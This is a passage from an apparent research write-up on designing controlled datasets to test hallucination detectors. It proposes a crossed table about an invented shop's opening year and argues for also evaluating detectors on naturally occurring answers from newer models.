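A small crossed dataset could apply the answer-only, swapped-evidence, word-overlap and length controls together. The question might be when a shop opened, with two passages and two answers:

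| Answer | Passage: "The shop opened in 1998 and the café in 2008" | Passage: "The shop opened in 2008 and the café in 1998" |
|---|---|---|
| "The shop opened in 1998" | Faithful | Hallucinated |
| "The shop opened in 2008" | Hallucinated | Faithful |

Each answer appears once with each label, so any detector that uses only the answer has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The answers have the same length and the passages contain the same words, so length and word overlap don't help either. A detector can succeed only by identifying which year the passage gives for the shop. The shop is invented, so the model cannot have learned the date in training.

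Such examples would have to cover many subjects and kinds of error, and a detector could pass them but still miss the errors that models make in practice. Researchers would therefore also need to test the detector on naturally occurring answers and report the results separately for each task and writer.

Those answers should also come from newer models. The hidden-state tests used open-weight models, none of which was at the frontier in late 2026. The models in *PARALLAX* had at most 72 billion parameters. An open model can process a closed model's answers, as CORTEX does, but the strongest model with answers in RAGTruth is GPT-4. If newer models write their false statements in the same style as their true ones, detectors that depend on wording will lose more accuracy than those that compare the answer with the evidence.
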